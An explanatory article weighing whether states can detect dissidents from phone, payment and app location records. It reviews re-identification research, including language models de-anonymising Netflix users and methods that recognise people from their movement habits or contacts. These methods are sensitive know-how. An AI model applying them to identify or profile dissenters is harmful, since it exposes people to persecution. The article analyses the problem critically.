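# Detecting Dissent from Population-Scale Behavioural Data

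## What behavioural traces are and what it means to detect dissent in them

A behavioural trace is a record that an ordinary act leaves behind, as when a phone connects to a mast, a customer pays by card or an app sends its location to an advertiser. Phone operators, banks, data brokers and public authorities hold such records on large parts of the population. Detecting dissent in them means searching the records for people who oppose a government or organise against it, including people who have never said so in public. Call records alone often run to millions or billions of entries a day, according to UN-CEBD's *Planning a Mobile Phone Data Initiative*, a United Nations training manual. That is too many for people to read, so the search relies on statistical and machine-learning software.

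Suppose eight people meet every Thursday evening in a flat above a bakery to plan a campaign against their government. The group has no name or membership list, and its members post nothing about it. But they carry phones, buy things and travel across town.

### The records and who holds them

Each member's phone operator keeps call detail records for billing, with one entry per call, text message or data session. A standard entry holds a subscriber code, the time, the mast and the type of event. Some also identify the other party. *Inequality, Crime and Public Health* (2022), a survey of urban data research, describes a call record as listing the caller, the person called, the time and the duration. The records never include what people say or write. If the eight ring one another, such records show their ties; otherwise the operator has only their approximate positions. In the 2014 records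 that Orange Spain supplied for *Mobile phone records to feed activity-based travel demand models* (2018), a traffic study of Barcelona, the mast placed a phone to within about 100 to 200 metres, and even the most active users typically left 20 to 30 minutes between entries. A two-hour meeting would produce perhaps five entries from such a user, and possibly none from a member who rarely uses the phone. Phones that open data sessions all day presumably leave shorter gaps now, but a mast still covers the neighbours' homes as well as the flat.

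The operator also holds network signalling data, which fill the gaps between billing records. A phone exchanges technical messages with the network whenever it is on, so the operator can obtain its position every few seconds or minutes, even when nobody is using it. The locations are no more precise than in billing records, and the files are so much larger that UN-CEBD lists storage as a practical obstacle.

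App and advertising data give more precise locations. A phone's satellite receiver can fix its position to within a few metres, and an app with permission to read that position can pass it on. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation of a tracking product that governments buy, reports that data brokers usually collect from tracking software that outside firms build into apps and from the split-second auctions that decide which advert a user sees. In each auction, dozens or hundreds of firms receive the user's data whether or not they win. Brokers file the data under the advertising identifier, a code on the phone that lets them follow one device across apps. One screenshot in the report shows that the product had gathered 81 GPS positions over five days from the phone of a man in Abu Dhabi with 141 apps installed.

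These data are more precise but cover fewer people. A single operator may serve more than half of a country's phone users, while a single app reaches far fewer. The advertising industry also concedes that much of its location data is wrong. A broker might therefore place three of the eight phones inside the right building on a Thursday and have no data on the other five.

Payments leave thinner records, each placing one person at one till at one moment. The bank and the card company know that a member spent a small sum at the bakery at 18:40, and a shop with a loyalty scheme may know what was in the bag. ODNI (2022), a report by outside advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence, notes that purchase histories and loyalty-card data also reach brokers. Police forces, city authorities and private companies run number-plate readers and street cameras. A number-plate reader logs a plate,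 a place and a time, which point to the car's registered keeper and only indirectly to the driver. A street camera records images, which become a trace of a particular person only after a person or face-recognition software has matched a face to a name or a code.

### Two meanings of "aggregate"

No single record holder can detect the Thursday meeting from its own data. The mobile operator's records show phones near a bakery, the bank's show a card used inside it, and the plate reader's show a car turning into the street. Whether anyone can combine these records depends on what happens to them next. The word "aggregate" is ambiguous here because writers use it for two operations with opposite effects.

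Joining many sources into a single file per person strengthens inference. The advisers in ODNI quote an older official description of brokers who combine a few details from each source into a composite of someone's life, and they warn that nominally public information can add up to "sensitive aggregations". Joining records requires a common key, and the advertising identifier works well as one. According to *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, from the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, one broker took location data from advertising auctions and other brokers, matched them on the identifier, and bought phone numbers in clear text to go with the data. States can join records too. EPIC (2025), a US privacy organisation, has criticised reported federal plans for one central repository of personal data.

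The other operation is to combine people's data into totals or averages, such as the number of phones in a district each hour or average spending by postcode. The European Data Protection Board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), reserves the term "aggregate data" for this sense, data about groups with no individual records in it. Aggregation weakens inference, severely so for a small group. Suppose the district around the bakery holds 4,000 phones on an average Thursday evening. Even if every phone came and went independently, the count would vary from week to week with a standard deviation of about 63, the square root of 4,000, so eight extra phones would be too few to stand out. Averaging over fifty Thursdays reduces the noise to about nine, roughly the size of the group, but late shopping and evening classes, which also follow a weekly timetable, would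 account for far more of any difference between Thursdays and other days.

Someone who has two overlapping totals can still work out an individual's data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, while an internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, in one team, together earn €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a published result, is designed to block such attacks, but it doesn't protect the individual records that the publisher keeps.

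Mobilewalla's report on the George Floyd protests of June 2020 shows how easily the two senses of detecting dissent can overlap. The firm published aggregate data on the protesters' race and gender and on the share who came from the city where they marched. The FTC alleges that, to produce these figures, the firm identified individual devices at the protests and traced their earlier movements to see which places of worship they had visited.

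### Four tasks that pass for one

Suppose an authority obtains pseudonymous data on a whole city, in which codes replace names but each person's records are still linked. It might try to do at least four things with the data.

Re-identification links one of the coded records to a known person. The EDPB gives the example of an app's location data, cut into 24-hour tracks without names. If one track shows the same residential building every weeknight and the same commercial building from nine to five, a reader can infer the person's home and workplace, which together are nearly enough to name most people. The method would work on any of the eight, and equally well on people with no connection to the meeting, because it uses no information about the meeting.

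Event detection identifies unusual gatherings. Counts are enough to do this without naming anyone, provided that the gathering is large compared with the ordinary traffic of the place. A crowd of twenty thousand in a square would stand out, but a small meeting in a flat above a bakery would not.

Association inference concludes from behaviour that particular people are connected to one another. Citizen Lab describes a function in Webloc that looks for links between devices in the places they have visited. Given good enough data, software of that kind might detect that the same few phones come together every Thursday, but the phones of a choir, a card school or the residents of the building would produce the same pattern. In an example from the EDPB's guidelines, someone analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset and works out that a man called Alex belongs to a rowing club. That inference is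 possible because the dataset came from the club's own membership, so anyone in it is a member, whereas an undeclared group has supplied no such dataset.

Disposition inference goes further by concluding what a person thinks or is likely to do. Mobilewalla sold something close to it. The FTC alleges that, after political rallies and protests, the firm drew map boundaries around them, found the devices that had been inside, and sorted them into "audience segments" for clients. FTC commissioners Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter wrote that the segments on sale included people who take part in political rallies and workers involved in union organising. Such a segment establishes only presence. Reporters, police officers, street vendors and counter-demonstrators were also inside the boundary, and they cannot be sorted by opinion from location data alone.

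Success at one of these tasks does not show that the others are feasible, though people often cite it as if it did. Each task has its own right answer and needs its own check. Researchers can test re-identification against people whose records they already know, and event detection against news reports. To test association they need a reliable list of who knows whom, and to test disposition they need to know what people believe, which usually means a survey or a vote. A system that names 95 per cent of coded records correctly may do no better than chance at identifying dissidents. Combining the tasks can even make matters worse for the person concerned, since good re-identification attaches a real name and address to a poor guess about loyalty.

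It also matters whether the search starts from somebody already known. A 2007 US reporting statute, the U.S. Code's *§ 2000ee–3*, makes this distinction by defining data mining as pattern-based analysis and excluding look-ups that begin with a particular person or group. The digital-rights group EFF found three US agencies searching a national number-plate network for activists from Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights organisation that practises civil disobedience. These were look-ups, because the police already knew whom they wanted. Citizen Lab remarks that in targeted surveillance it does not matter if 90 per cent of the data is flawed, so long as the target's device is in the set. Finding the eight above the bakery would be a pattern search, which is much harder and needs far more reliable data, because any flawed record could cast suspicion on the wrong person.

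### How to count the errors

Four measures describe how well such a search works. In an invented example, a system examines 1,000 people, 20 of whom belong to the group it is meant to find.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the group | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Does not belong | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that belongs to the group, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. Recall is the share of the group that the system flags, 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the group whom the system flags, 49 out of 980, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the group, 16 out of 65, or about 25 per cent.

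Recall is the relevant measure for a member of the group who wants to know the chance of being discovered. An official with the list of 65 names, or a citizen who finds their own name on it, should look at precision, which is low here because three in four of the names are wrong. Overall accuracy, which vendors and newspapers like to quote, helps none of them, because the system classifies 947 of the 1,000 people correctly while a system that flagged nobody would get 980 right.

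The precision needed depends on who is using the list. The EDPB treats an inference as effective only if it is reliable enough to single somebody out and treat them differently. Its example of one that falls short is an analyst who has correctly guessed one employee's salary but cannot tell whose it is. By that standard, a list on which one name in four is correct is weak evidence against anyone on it. But a police force willing to question or frighten all 65 people may find it usable.

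### Three kinds of dissent

All four measures depend on someone having decided who belongs to the group, and "dissent" covers at least three very different populations. Open protesters act in public, where others can observe them. Members of an organised opposition work together for a political end, perhaps in secret. People who disagree privately hold an opinion that they may never act on or mention.

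Demonstrators, underground networks and the privately discontented differ in number by orders of magnitude. In an imaginary country of ten million adults, a large demonstration might draw 50,000 people (0.5 per cent), and the core of an underground network might number 1,000 (0.01 per cent). Three million (30 per cent) might privately wish the government gone. A system built to find the 1,000 must therefore distinguish them from a discontented public 3,000 times larger, many of whom will read, travel and associate in much the same ways.

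Different kinds of dissent also require different tasks. Event detection can find a demonstration, and re-identification can follow if the authorities want names. Finding an organised network requires association inference, plus some reason to think the association is political. Private disagreement need not involve a gathering or a tie to anyone, so disposition inference is the only task that applies. The eight people above the bakery are organised opposition, and in a city of a million adults they make up fewer than one person in 100,000.

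## Three views of how far detection can go

Writers on surveillance hold broadly three views on whether anyone could find the eight people above the bakery. The capability view is that sufficiently able AI can list a government's opponents even if they have never declared themselves. The statistical view is that such people are so rare, varied and well hidden that a search of the whole population could not find them without flagging mostly other people. The repression view is that accuracy matters less than the other two camps suppose, because a state can suppress dissent with crude suspicions, police follow-up and fear.

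### The capability view

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the boldest claim. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it "might be frighteningly plausible" to generate a complete list of everyone who disagrees with the government on any number of issues, even if they never say or do anything that makes it explicit. He argues that a sufficiently powerful AI system could probably break into any computer in the world, then read and make sense of all electronic communications, and perhaps of spoken ones too if there were devices to record them. By looking across billions of conversations, it could detect pockets of disloyalty as they formed, and a ruler could stamp them out before they grew. The ruler would also depend less on human agents, who sometimes balk at inhumane orders.

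Amodei's claim is about future systems, and he hedges it. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work unsupervised for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He bases his case for the list on what such a system ought to be able to do, rather than on a trial in which one produced such a list.

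In *AI and Mass Spying* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier had already explained why AI might make such a large difference. A private detective hired for surveillance, he writes, reports where the target went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one hired to spy also reports what the target said. Phones, payment cards and apps made surveillance cheap long ago, but spying stayed expensive because people had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Generative AI removes that limit, since it can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. Schneier concedes that the software misses things and gets others wrong, but he replies that human listeners do too, and that software, unlike a human listener, can be copied a million times.

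Many of the uses he expects bear directly on dissent. An official could ask for everyone planning to attend a political protest. To uncover an organisation's structure, the official could look for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, and then for the people they pass those instructions on to. The official could also identify someone's confidants by finding out whom they tell secrets. Another of his examples doesn't require conversations, and he treats it as something mass surveillance already allows. It involves finding pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart. He calls this "a sign of a secret meeting", though two friends who met at a cinema would leave the same pattern.

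By 2026, writers were describing some of this as already happening. In June, Schneier noted in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) that people could now ask an AI plain-language questions about video footage and get answers. He quoted a European official whose country uses the technology: "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects". A month later, in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, he wrote that work which once needed human analysts is "now automated", though he still placed the tracking of everything people do in public "in the near future". David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical, and that AI has made it trivial.

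Amodei's claims about the present are narrower than the claims in his January essay. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published in February, explained why Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. He wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He did not say that such a picture reveals a person's politics, though it may suggest them.

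A researcher from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, goes further in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). Older police and intelligence software linked datasets by finding the same name or phone number in both. Language models can also recognise a person by the content and style of their writing, and they have matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. Studies have found that the models can infer political ideology from text that does not state it. An analyst could therefore search a dataset by trait instead of by name, for example to find people likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement.

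| Claim | Who makes it | Data it relies on | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers plain-language questions about video | Schneier, June 2026 | Camera footage | Present |
| AI assembles scattered records into a picture of a person's life | Amodei, February 2026 | Movements, browsing, associations | Present |
| Language models infer political views that a text does not state | Just Security, 2026 | Writing | Present |
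| AI finds everyone planning to attend a protest | Schneier, 2023 | Conversations | Future when he wrote |
| AI tracks everything people do in public | Schneier, July 2026 | Cameras, face recognition, databases | Near future |
| AI lists everyone who disagrees with the government | Amodei, January 2026 | All communications | Future, with "might" |

The claims about political opinion all rely on people's words, while the claims about behavioural traces are about joining records and answering questions about them. This difference matters for the eight people above the bakery, who post nothing. If a state can listen to them through their phones, the capability view has a strong case, because people planning a campaign against their government presumably talk about it. If the state has only mast records, card payments and app locations, the view also needs evidence that those records contain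 enough information about politics. A more intelligent analyst can find patterns that people have overlooked, but only if the records contain them.

### The statistical view

In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government explored whether software could find terrorists by searching ordinary records for patterns. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argued that it could not, and remains the classic case against such searches. Jonas and Harper wrote it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, but Jonas was a chief scientist in data analysis at IBM and did not object to the technology itself.

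They began with the lack of examples. A retailer can learn what a good customer looks like from millions of shoppers, and a card company can learn from thousands of known frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks come once or twice every few years, and each differs from the last in planning and execution, so there is no pattern to learn. Searching for anything unusual instead could do worse than picking names at random, because everybody is unusual in some respect, and a plotter who behaves as normally as possible will pass such a test more easily than an innocent eccentric. Rarity compounds the problem, since a method that is wrong about only 1 per cent of people would still flag some three million innocent Americans. Marketers accept lists on which more than nine names in ten are wrong because a wasted letter costs about a dollar, but in a terrorism inquiry each wrong name takes up investigators'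 time and may lead to somebody losing their liberty.

Their best illustration is an apparently successful search by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. In the days after the attacks, he searched for people in America with traits that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. An early pass gave him 32,000 names. His eventual list of the 1,200 biggest threats included five of the 19 hijackers. Recall was therefore 26 per cent and precision about 0.4 per cent, even though the hijackers' identities and methods were already known.

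Jonas and Harper thought the data had some use. The authorities suspected two of the hijackers before the attacks, and one was in the San Diego phone book. Members of the group had shared flats, phone numbers, a credit card and a frequent-flyer number, so investigators who started with those two names could have followed the ties to others. But Jonas and Harper rejected the pattern search that would be needed to find the eight.

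Two years later, a National Research Council committee of scientists and other experts reached a similar conclusion in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). The committee called automated terrorist identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", arguing that unusual patterns have far more innocent explanations than guilty ones and that the false leads would exhaust any investigating force. It accepted that software might help analysts look for patterns they already had reason to suspect, provided that nobody was arrested or denied their rights based on the result alone.

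The committee also explained why success in business does not carry over to finding plotters. A bank that queries a payment can ring the customer, find out whether it was fraud, and correct its software, but an agency seldom learns who was a plotter. Linking databases adds errors, because a false match can merge two people's records. The committee found good scientific support for reading simple emotions from behaviour and bodily signs, weak support for detecting deception, and none for reading terrorist intent or beliefs. That last finding is only indirect evidence about inferring disposition from phone or payment records, since the committee was judging methods such as the analysis of facial images and brain activity.

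Taipale (2007) disputed the statistical view in Senate testimony a month after the Cato paper, arguing that counterterrorism needed predictive tools, with audit and access controls to keep them under familiar forms of oversight. Both sides were discussing terrorists. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, had compared the search for plots to looking for a needle in a haystack and wrote that adding hay would not help. A reader, Joe Buck, commented on the essay that data mining would work well against an opposition party or political demonstrators, because they are numerous and operate mostly in the open.

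Buck's objection holds in some cases. A state that has photographed and arrested thousands of protesters has plenty of examples to learn from, and if 30 per cent of adults are privately discontented, the people it is looking for aren't rare. A list of them would also be less useful, because nearly one in three adults picked at random would belong on it. The statistical view is strongest for the underground network, whose members are about as rare as terrorists, hide what they do, and may not resemble any group the police have caught before.

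Several writers have restated the view since 2024. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a system that checks 1,000 attributes, such as visits to particular places, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is practically zero, but a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. Pollanen, a mathematician, adds that reliability falls as data accumulate. That is true if the threshold stays at 15, since the same formula gives more than 80,000 false alerts with 2,000 attributes. If the threshold also doubles, to 30, the expected number drops below one. More data can therefore help, but only if the people sought match that many attributes, and if matching one attribute does not make an innocent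 person more likely to match another, as it often does in real movements.

Better AI is still limited by the rarity of the people it is meant to find. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a study of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, proves that for a given base rate, precision depends only on how much more readily a method flags the right people than the wrong ones. This holds for both neural networks and human judgement. A better system can improve precision only by separating the two groups more sharply, and the records may not contain the information to do so. *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, from heise online, describes an essay in which the political scientist Vera Wilde makes the same general case against mass screening for rare problems.

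Schneier, by contrast, has changed his emphasis. In 2006 he thought data mining would never uncover plots. In 2023 he listed finding "everyone who is plotting a crime" among the uses of mass spying, without returning to the problem of false alarms. Changes in technology help reconcile the two positions. An AI that can interpret conversations works from much better evidence than a program that sifts call and purchase records, so each of its flags may deserve more trust. But plotters are presumably no more common than they were in 2006, so false alarms may still be a problem.

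### The repression view

Someone who holds the repression view can accept all these error rates and still expect surveillance to crush dissent. Benson and Goldstein (2026) argue this in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, after studying leaked files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese surveillance company. They say current capabilities of such systems "remain unclear" and the predictions may be weaker than the designers hope. But they argue that even imperfect modelling can widen repression, because mistaken inferences draw in harmless people and fear spreads to everyone else. The state now acts on what it believes citizens will do rather than what they have done, and its mistakes are hard to correct because nobody can prove what they would have done.

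Civil-liberties researchers have described how a weak inference can lead to a decision about a person. The Brennan Center researcher writing for Just Security notes that analysts tend to presume a computer's output is right, and cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. Analysts may also expect more blame for ignoring a flag that proves true than for acting on one that proves false. The person flagged may lose an immigration benefit, get a visit from the police, or be put on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge. These problems also arise without AI. During the Vietnam War, a US Army programme with some 1,500 agents monitored civil rights, anti-war and women's groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

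Surveillance can deter people through fear with even less information. In July 2026 Schneier quoted Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle, who had said that citizens would "be on their best behavior" because of constant recording and reporting. "The chilling effects are the point," Schneier commented. He also described Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities had blacklisted over unpaid loans. When Duan visited Beijing, a camera system at an intersection recognised him and put his face, name and identity number on a large screen with a message that he was untrustworthy. The system had only matched his face to a list, without inferring anything about his opinions, but everyone at the intersection could see that it worked.

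Asher's list shows why a police force might want a search that is nearly always wrong. Finding five hijackers among 1,200 names is a poor result for the people on the list, but in a country of 300 million it is about 66,000 times better than choosing people at random. A large force could interview all 1,200. The public may not object much. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) repeats the statistical argument that even very accurate mass surveillance must produce many false positives, but its experiment found surprisingly high acceptance of them.

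The repression view has weaknesses too. Officers who chase the wrong names have less time for the right ones, as Jonas and Harper warned. Fear also depends on people believing that obedience will protect them, and a system that flags the loyal as readily as the disloyal undermines that belief. Benson and Goldstein do not measure how far imperfect modelling has widened repression anywhere, so their claim is still only a plausible argument about what such a system would do. Frightening a population also differs from detecting a network, since the eight might stop meeting out of fear without the state ever learning that they existed.

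### Where the views part

The capability and statistical views imply opposite predictions about how well a search would perform, whereas the repression view is mainly about what happens when it performs badly. Some findings would therefore decide between the first two views without affecting the third. Six points can be tested with evidence.

One is whether individuals can still be identified in very large datasets. A few known places and times might single out one person among a million but not among fifty million, where more people share the same routines. If a few points are still enough in data covering a whole country, that supports a step the capability view needs. It also supports the repression view, because anyone who comes under suspicion can then be traced to a name and address. If people become harder to tell apart as the dataset grows, that favours the statistical view.

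Researchers also need to find the smallest gathering that software can detect. The strongest evidence for the capability view would be a test in which software found meetings of eight or ten people without knowing the place or time in advance, and distinguished them from choirs and card groups. If only crowds of thousands stand out from ordinary traffic, the statistical view is right about the bakery. The repression view could hold even then, because a state that can detect only large crowds can still punish people for joining them.

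The central dispute is whether software can infer people's ties and political views. A fair test has to include people who have said nothing in public. If software could accurately infer their ties and views from behavioural traces alone, that would be strong evidence for the capability view. If the accuracy comes mainly from known activists, or from guessing that people vote like their neighbours, the statistical view holds up. If officials still treat neighbourhood or religion as proof of disloyalty, that would support the repression view.

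The best evidence on how much errors matter is what agencies do with bad lists. If they abandon systems because false leads overwhelm their investigators, Jonas and Harper were right about the economics. If they keep using lists that are mostly wrong, and opposition shrinks, the repression view is right. The capability view needs evidence that is harder to obtain. It requires high precision measured on a real population, with checks on the people the system did not flag as well as those it did.

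People who know they are being watched may avoid certain places, contacts and subjects until an opponent's records look like everyone else's. Evidence of this would support the statistical view, because opponents would be harder to find and patterns learned from older data would be unreliable. It would also support the repression view if the same caution kept people from organising. The capability view would be stronger if software could still tell cautious opponents from cautious bystanders, or if the effort to hide left a detectable pattern.

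The last question is whether formal privacy protects groups as well as individuals. Even where differential privacy hides every individual, a neighbourhood's shared behaviour may remain visible. If published statistics still let a state locate a discontented district, that supports the repression view, because the state can send police there without knowing anyone's name. The statistical view is stronger if the protection also hides a group of eight, at least for anyone who has only the published figures. A state that holds the original records isn't limited to those figures. The National Research Council committee called the privacy-preserving examination of identifiable records "a contradiction in terms", because without a near-perfect profile an analyst must look at innocent people's files to find out that they are innocent.

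## Picking out one person in a large set of records

Finding the eight people above the bakery would require, among other things, re-identifying their coded records. Researchers have studied re-identification for almost thirty years. In large populations, it works well for some kinds of record and badly for others. Recovering individuals from published counts is a separate problem.

### From birth dates to phone masts

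In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in a dataset that contained no names. She knew his postcode, date of birth and sex, and the dataset listed all three. She later estimated that these three facts single out 87 per cent of Americans. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) begins its account of the field with this estimate.

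Critics object that a match does not prove identity, because published datasets are usually incomplete. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give the example of an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. If an employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee, the insurer can reply that it may belong to someone else with the same traits. To answer this objection, Rocher and colleagues estimated how common each combination of traits is in the whole population. They put the chance that nobody else shared Weld's three traits at 58 per cent. The chance that Sweeney's match was right was higher, at 77 per cent, because even if one other person shared those traits, a guess between the two would be right half the time. If the records had also listed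 how many children he had (five), the figure would have been 99.8 per cent. Fifteen such attributes would make 99.98 per cent of people in Massachusetts unique.

Behavioural traces usually contain many more than fifteen details. Netflix once published film ratings for a contest, with customers identified by codes, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) reports that the pair showed that close to 90 per cent of people in the data could be re-identified.

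The original attack needed a purpose-built algorithm. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do the same job from general instructions. The software had to find one Netflix user in a pool of 1,000 from a few of that user's ratings, with some of the stars altered and the dates shifted by up to three weeks. With eight ratings, the old algorithm and the models all found the right user at least 97 per cent of the time, so the models' main advantage was that nobody had to design the method. With only two ratings, the algorithm found the right user 56 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 53 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5.

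In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues applied the same idea to the phone records of 1.5 million people. They found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people. Their measure, unicity, is the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out from a given number of known points.

### Why so few points are enough

Statisticians call such data sparse because each person's record fills only a tiny fraction of the possible entries. A phone user could appear at any of thousands of masts in any hour of the year, but appears at only a handful of masts in a few hundred of those hours. Two people's entries therefore rarely coincide.

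Suppose one phone in 5,000 has an entry at a given mast in a given hour. If people moved independently of one another, two known points, each a mast and an hour, would fit one phone in 25 million, and three would fit one in 125 billion. Real movements overlap more, because neighbours use the same masts and most people sleep and work at similar times. In records of a million people over three months, Farzanehfar and colleagues found that two points were enough to single out 69 per cent of people, three points 93 per cent and four points 98 per cent. Each record showed only the hour and the nearest mast, with a resolution of roughly a square kilometre.

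They also tested what makes people's records distinctive. When they shuffled each person's records so that the times no longer matched the places, unicity barely changed. A person's mix of places and the times at which they use the phone are therefore distinctive even without a strict routine linking them. But when they gave simulated people masts scattered at random over the whole map, unicity came out too high. Real people keep to connected areas, so they resemble their neighbours more than a simple calculation would predict.

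### From one million people to sixty million

The dispute described earlier was over whether such results hold for a whole country. Khaled El Emam, a critic of these studies, had estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues replied that his method assumes every record is either unique or has exactly one duplicate, which always produces the lowest possible figure. When they applied the method to a sample of 200,000 people from their own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30 per cent of a million people, but the true figure was about 70 per cent.

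They estimate that four points would single out 93 per cent of people in a dataset of 60 million, with a lower bound of 22 per cent. The two figures differ so much because they come from different methods.

The 93 per cent comes from a simulation. The researchers generated artificial people, gave each one ten connected masts and a realistic spread of records across places and hours, then counted how many were unique. The simulation closely matched the real data up to a million people. Beyond that, its results depend on the same patterns holding in a larger population.

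The 22 per cent is based on a proof. As a dataset grows, unicity falls, but each additional million people reduces it by less than the million before. A straight line that continues the decline measured just below one million people therefore gives a lower bound for larger datasets. Extended over another 59 million people, that line falls to 22 per cent. With five points, the decline at one million is so slight that the line falls only to 87 per cent. The proof treats people as moving independently, which couples and colleagues do not, but such ties should matter little to a national average.

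The simulation is still sensitive to its inputs. When the researchers varied how often people use their phones and how they divide their time among places, four points singled out an average of 88 per cent of people in a population of 20 million, but the share fell as low as 43 per cent. Even 43 per cent is far from El Emam's figure. The evidence from location records favours the capability view on its first disagreement with the statistical view.

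Unicity is a narrow measure, however, because researchers calculate it with points drawn at random from the person's own record. Someone who sees a woman enter the bakery at seven has a usable point only if her phone made an entry there in that hour. The choice of points also matters. Four sightings at the flat on four Thursdays would fit everyone who lives in the building and, if their phones made entries each time, all eight members. A few sightings elsewhere would probably distinguish them.

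### Recognising people by their habits

Matching points also requires information from the same period as the records, which an outsider often lacks. Tournier and de Montjoye (2022) removed that requirement in *Expanding the attack surface*. They used ten weeks of call records from half a million people, then tried to recognise each person from records of the following five weeks, which shared no entries with the first set.

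Their software summarises each person's habits as a set of histograms, such as how often the person uses each mast. It then compares two summaries by measuring how much uncertainty is added when they are mixed. Two summaries of the same person are similar, so mixing them adds little. The software picked the right person out of half a million in 79 per cent of cases, and the right person was among its top ten candidates in 93 per cent. It also estimated the probability that each match was correct. When that estimate was above 95 per cent, the match was wrong in about 5 per cent of cases, and this error rate did not rise when half the people being searched for were missing from the records.

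Blurring the locations by shifting every position a random distance, averaging 600 metres, reduced the success rate only to 71 per cent. Shifts averaging two kilometres reduced it to 59 per cent. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point for each week between the two periods. People who visited more places or lived in less crowded areas were easier to recognise.

Tournier and de Montjoye also tried the method on online grocery orders, using what people bought instead of where they went. It recognised 65 per cent of 85,000 shoppers, although the average customer ordered only about once a fortnight. Web browsing is also distinctive. In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, researchers split ten hours of each person's browsing in two and compared the halves. A fingerprint of five elements was the same in both halves for 60 per cent of people, and one of fifteen elements for 90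 per cent. Such fingerprints may become less reliable over longer periods. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, which covers 3.5 million people in 33 countries, reports that people's sets of apps change steadily over a year as they try new ones and abandon old ones.

Contacts are harder to use to identify people. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (Creţu, Monti and colleagues, 2022) examined calls and texts among a mobile operator's customers. The researchers gave every phone a new code in each person's data, so the software could not look for the same numbers. A neural network instead learned the pattern of each person's contacts, including the timing, direction and length of calls. It recognised 15 per cent of 43,606 people a week later from their direct contacts alone. When the data also included whom those contacts called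 and texted, it recognised 52 per cent after a week and 24 per cent after 20 weeks. In Bluetooth records of which phones had been close together, covering just over 500 people, the method recognised 26 per cent from direct contacts alone.

These results weaken the common safeguard of changing the codes regularly so that nobody can follow a person from one month to the next. But to find somebody by their habits, Tournier and de Montjoye needed five weeks of that person's movements from another source, and the better result on contacts also needed the calls of the person's friends. An operator or a state might have such material on a named person, but a stranger usually would not. These experiments did not test what a searcher could learn from contacts about the relationship between two people.

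### How accuracy falls as the population grows

Most of these tests used thousands of people, or at most about a million. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives a method for predicting from a small test how well a technique will identify people in a larger population.

They begin with the idea of an anonymity set, a group of people whom the available information cannot tell apart. Someone alone in their set is certain to be identified correctly, while someone in a set of four has a one in four chance. Correctness is the average of these chances over everybody:

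κ = (1/n) × Σ 1/|S(x)|

Here κ is the correctness, n is the number of people, and |S(x)| is the size of the set containing person x. If four out of ten people are unique, two share a pattern and four share another, the sum is 4 + (2 × ½) + (4 × ¼) = 6, so correctness is 60 per cent. Each set adds one to the sum, whatever its size, so correctness is the number of distinguishable patterns divided by the number of people.

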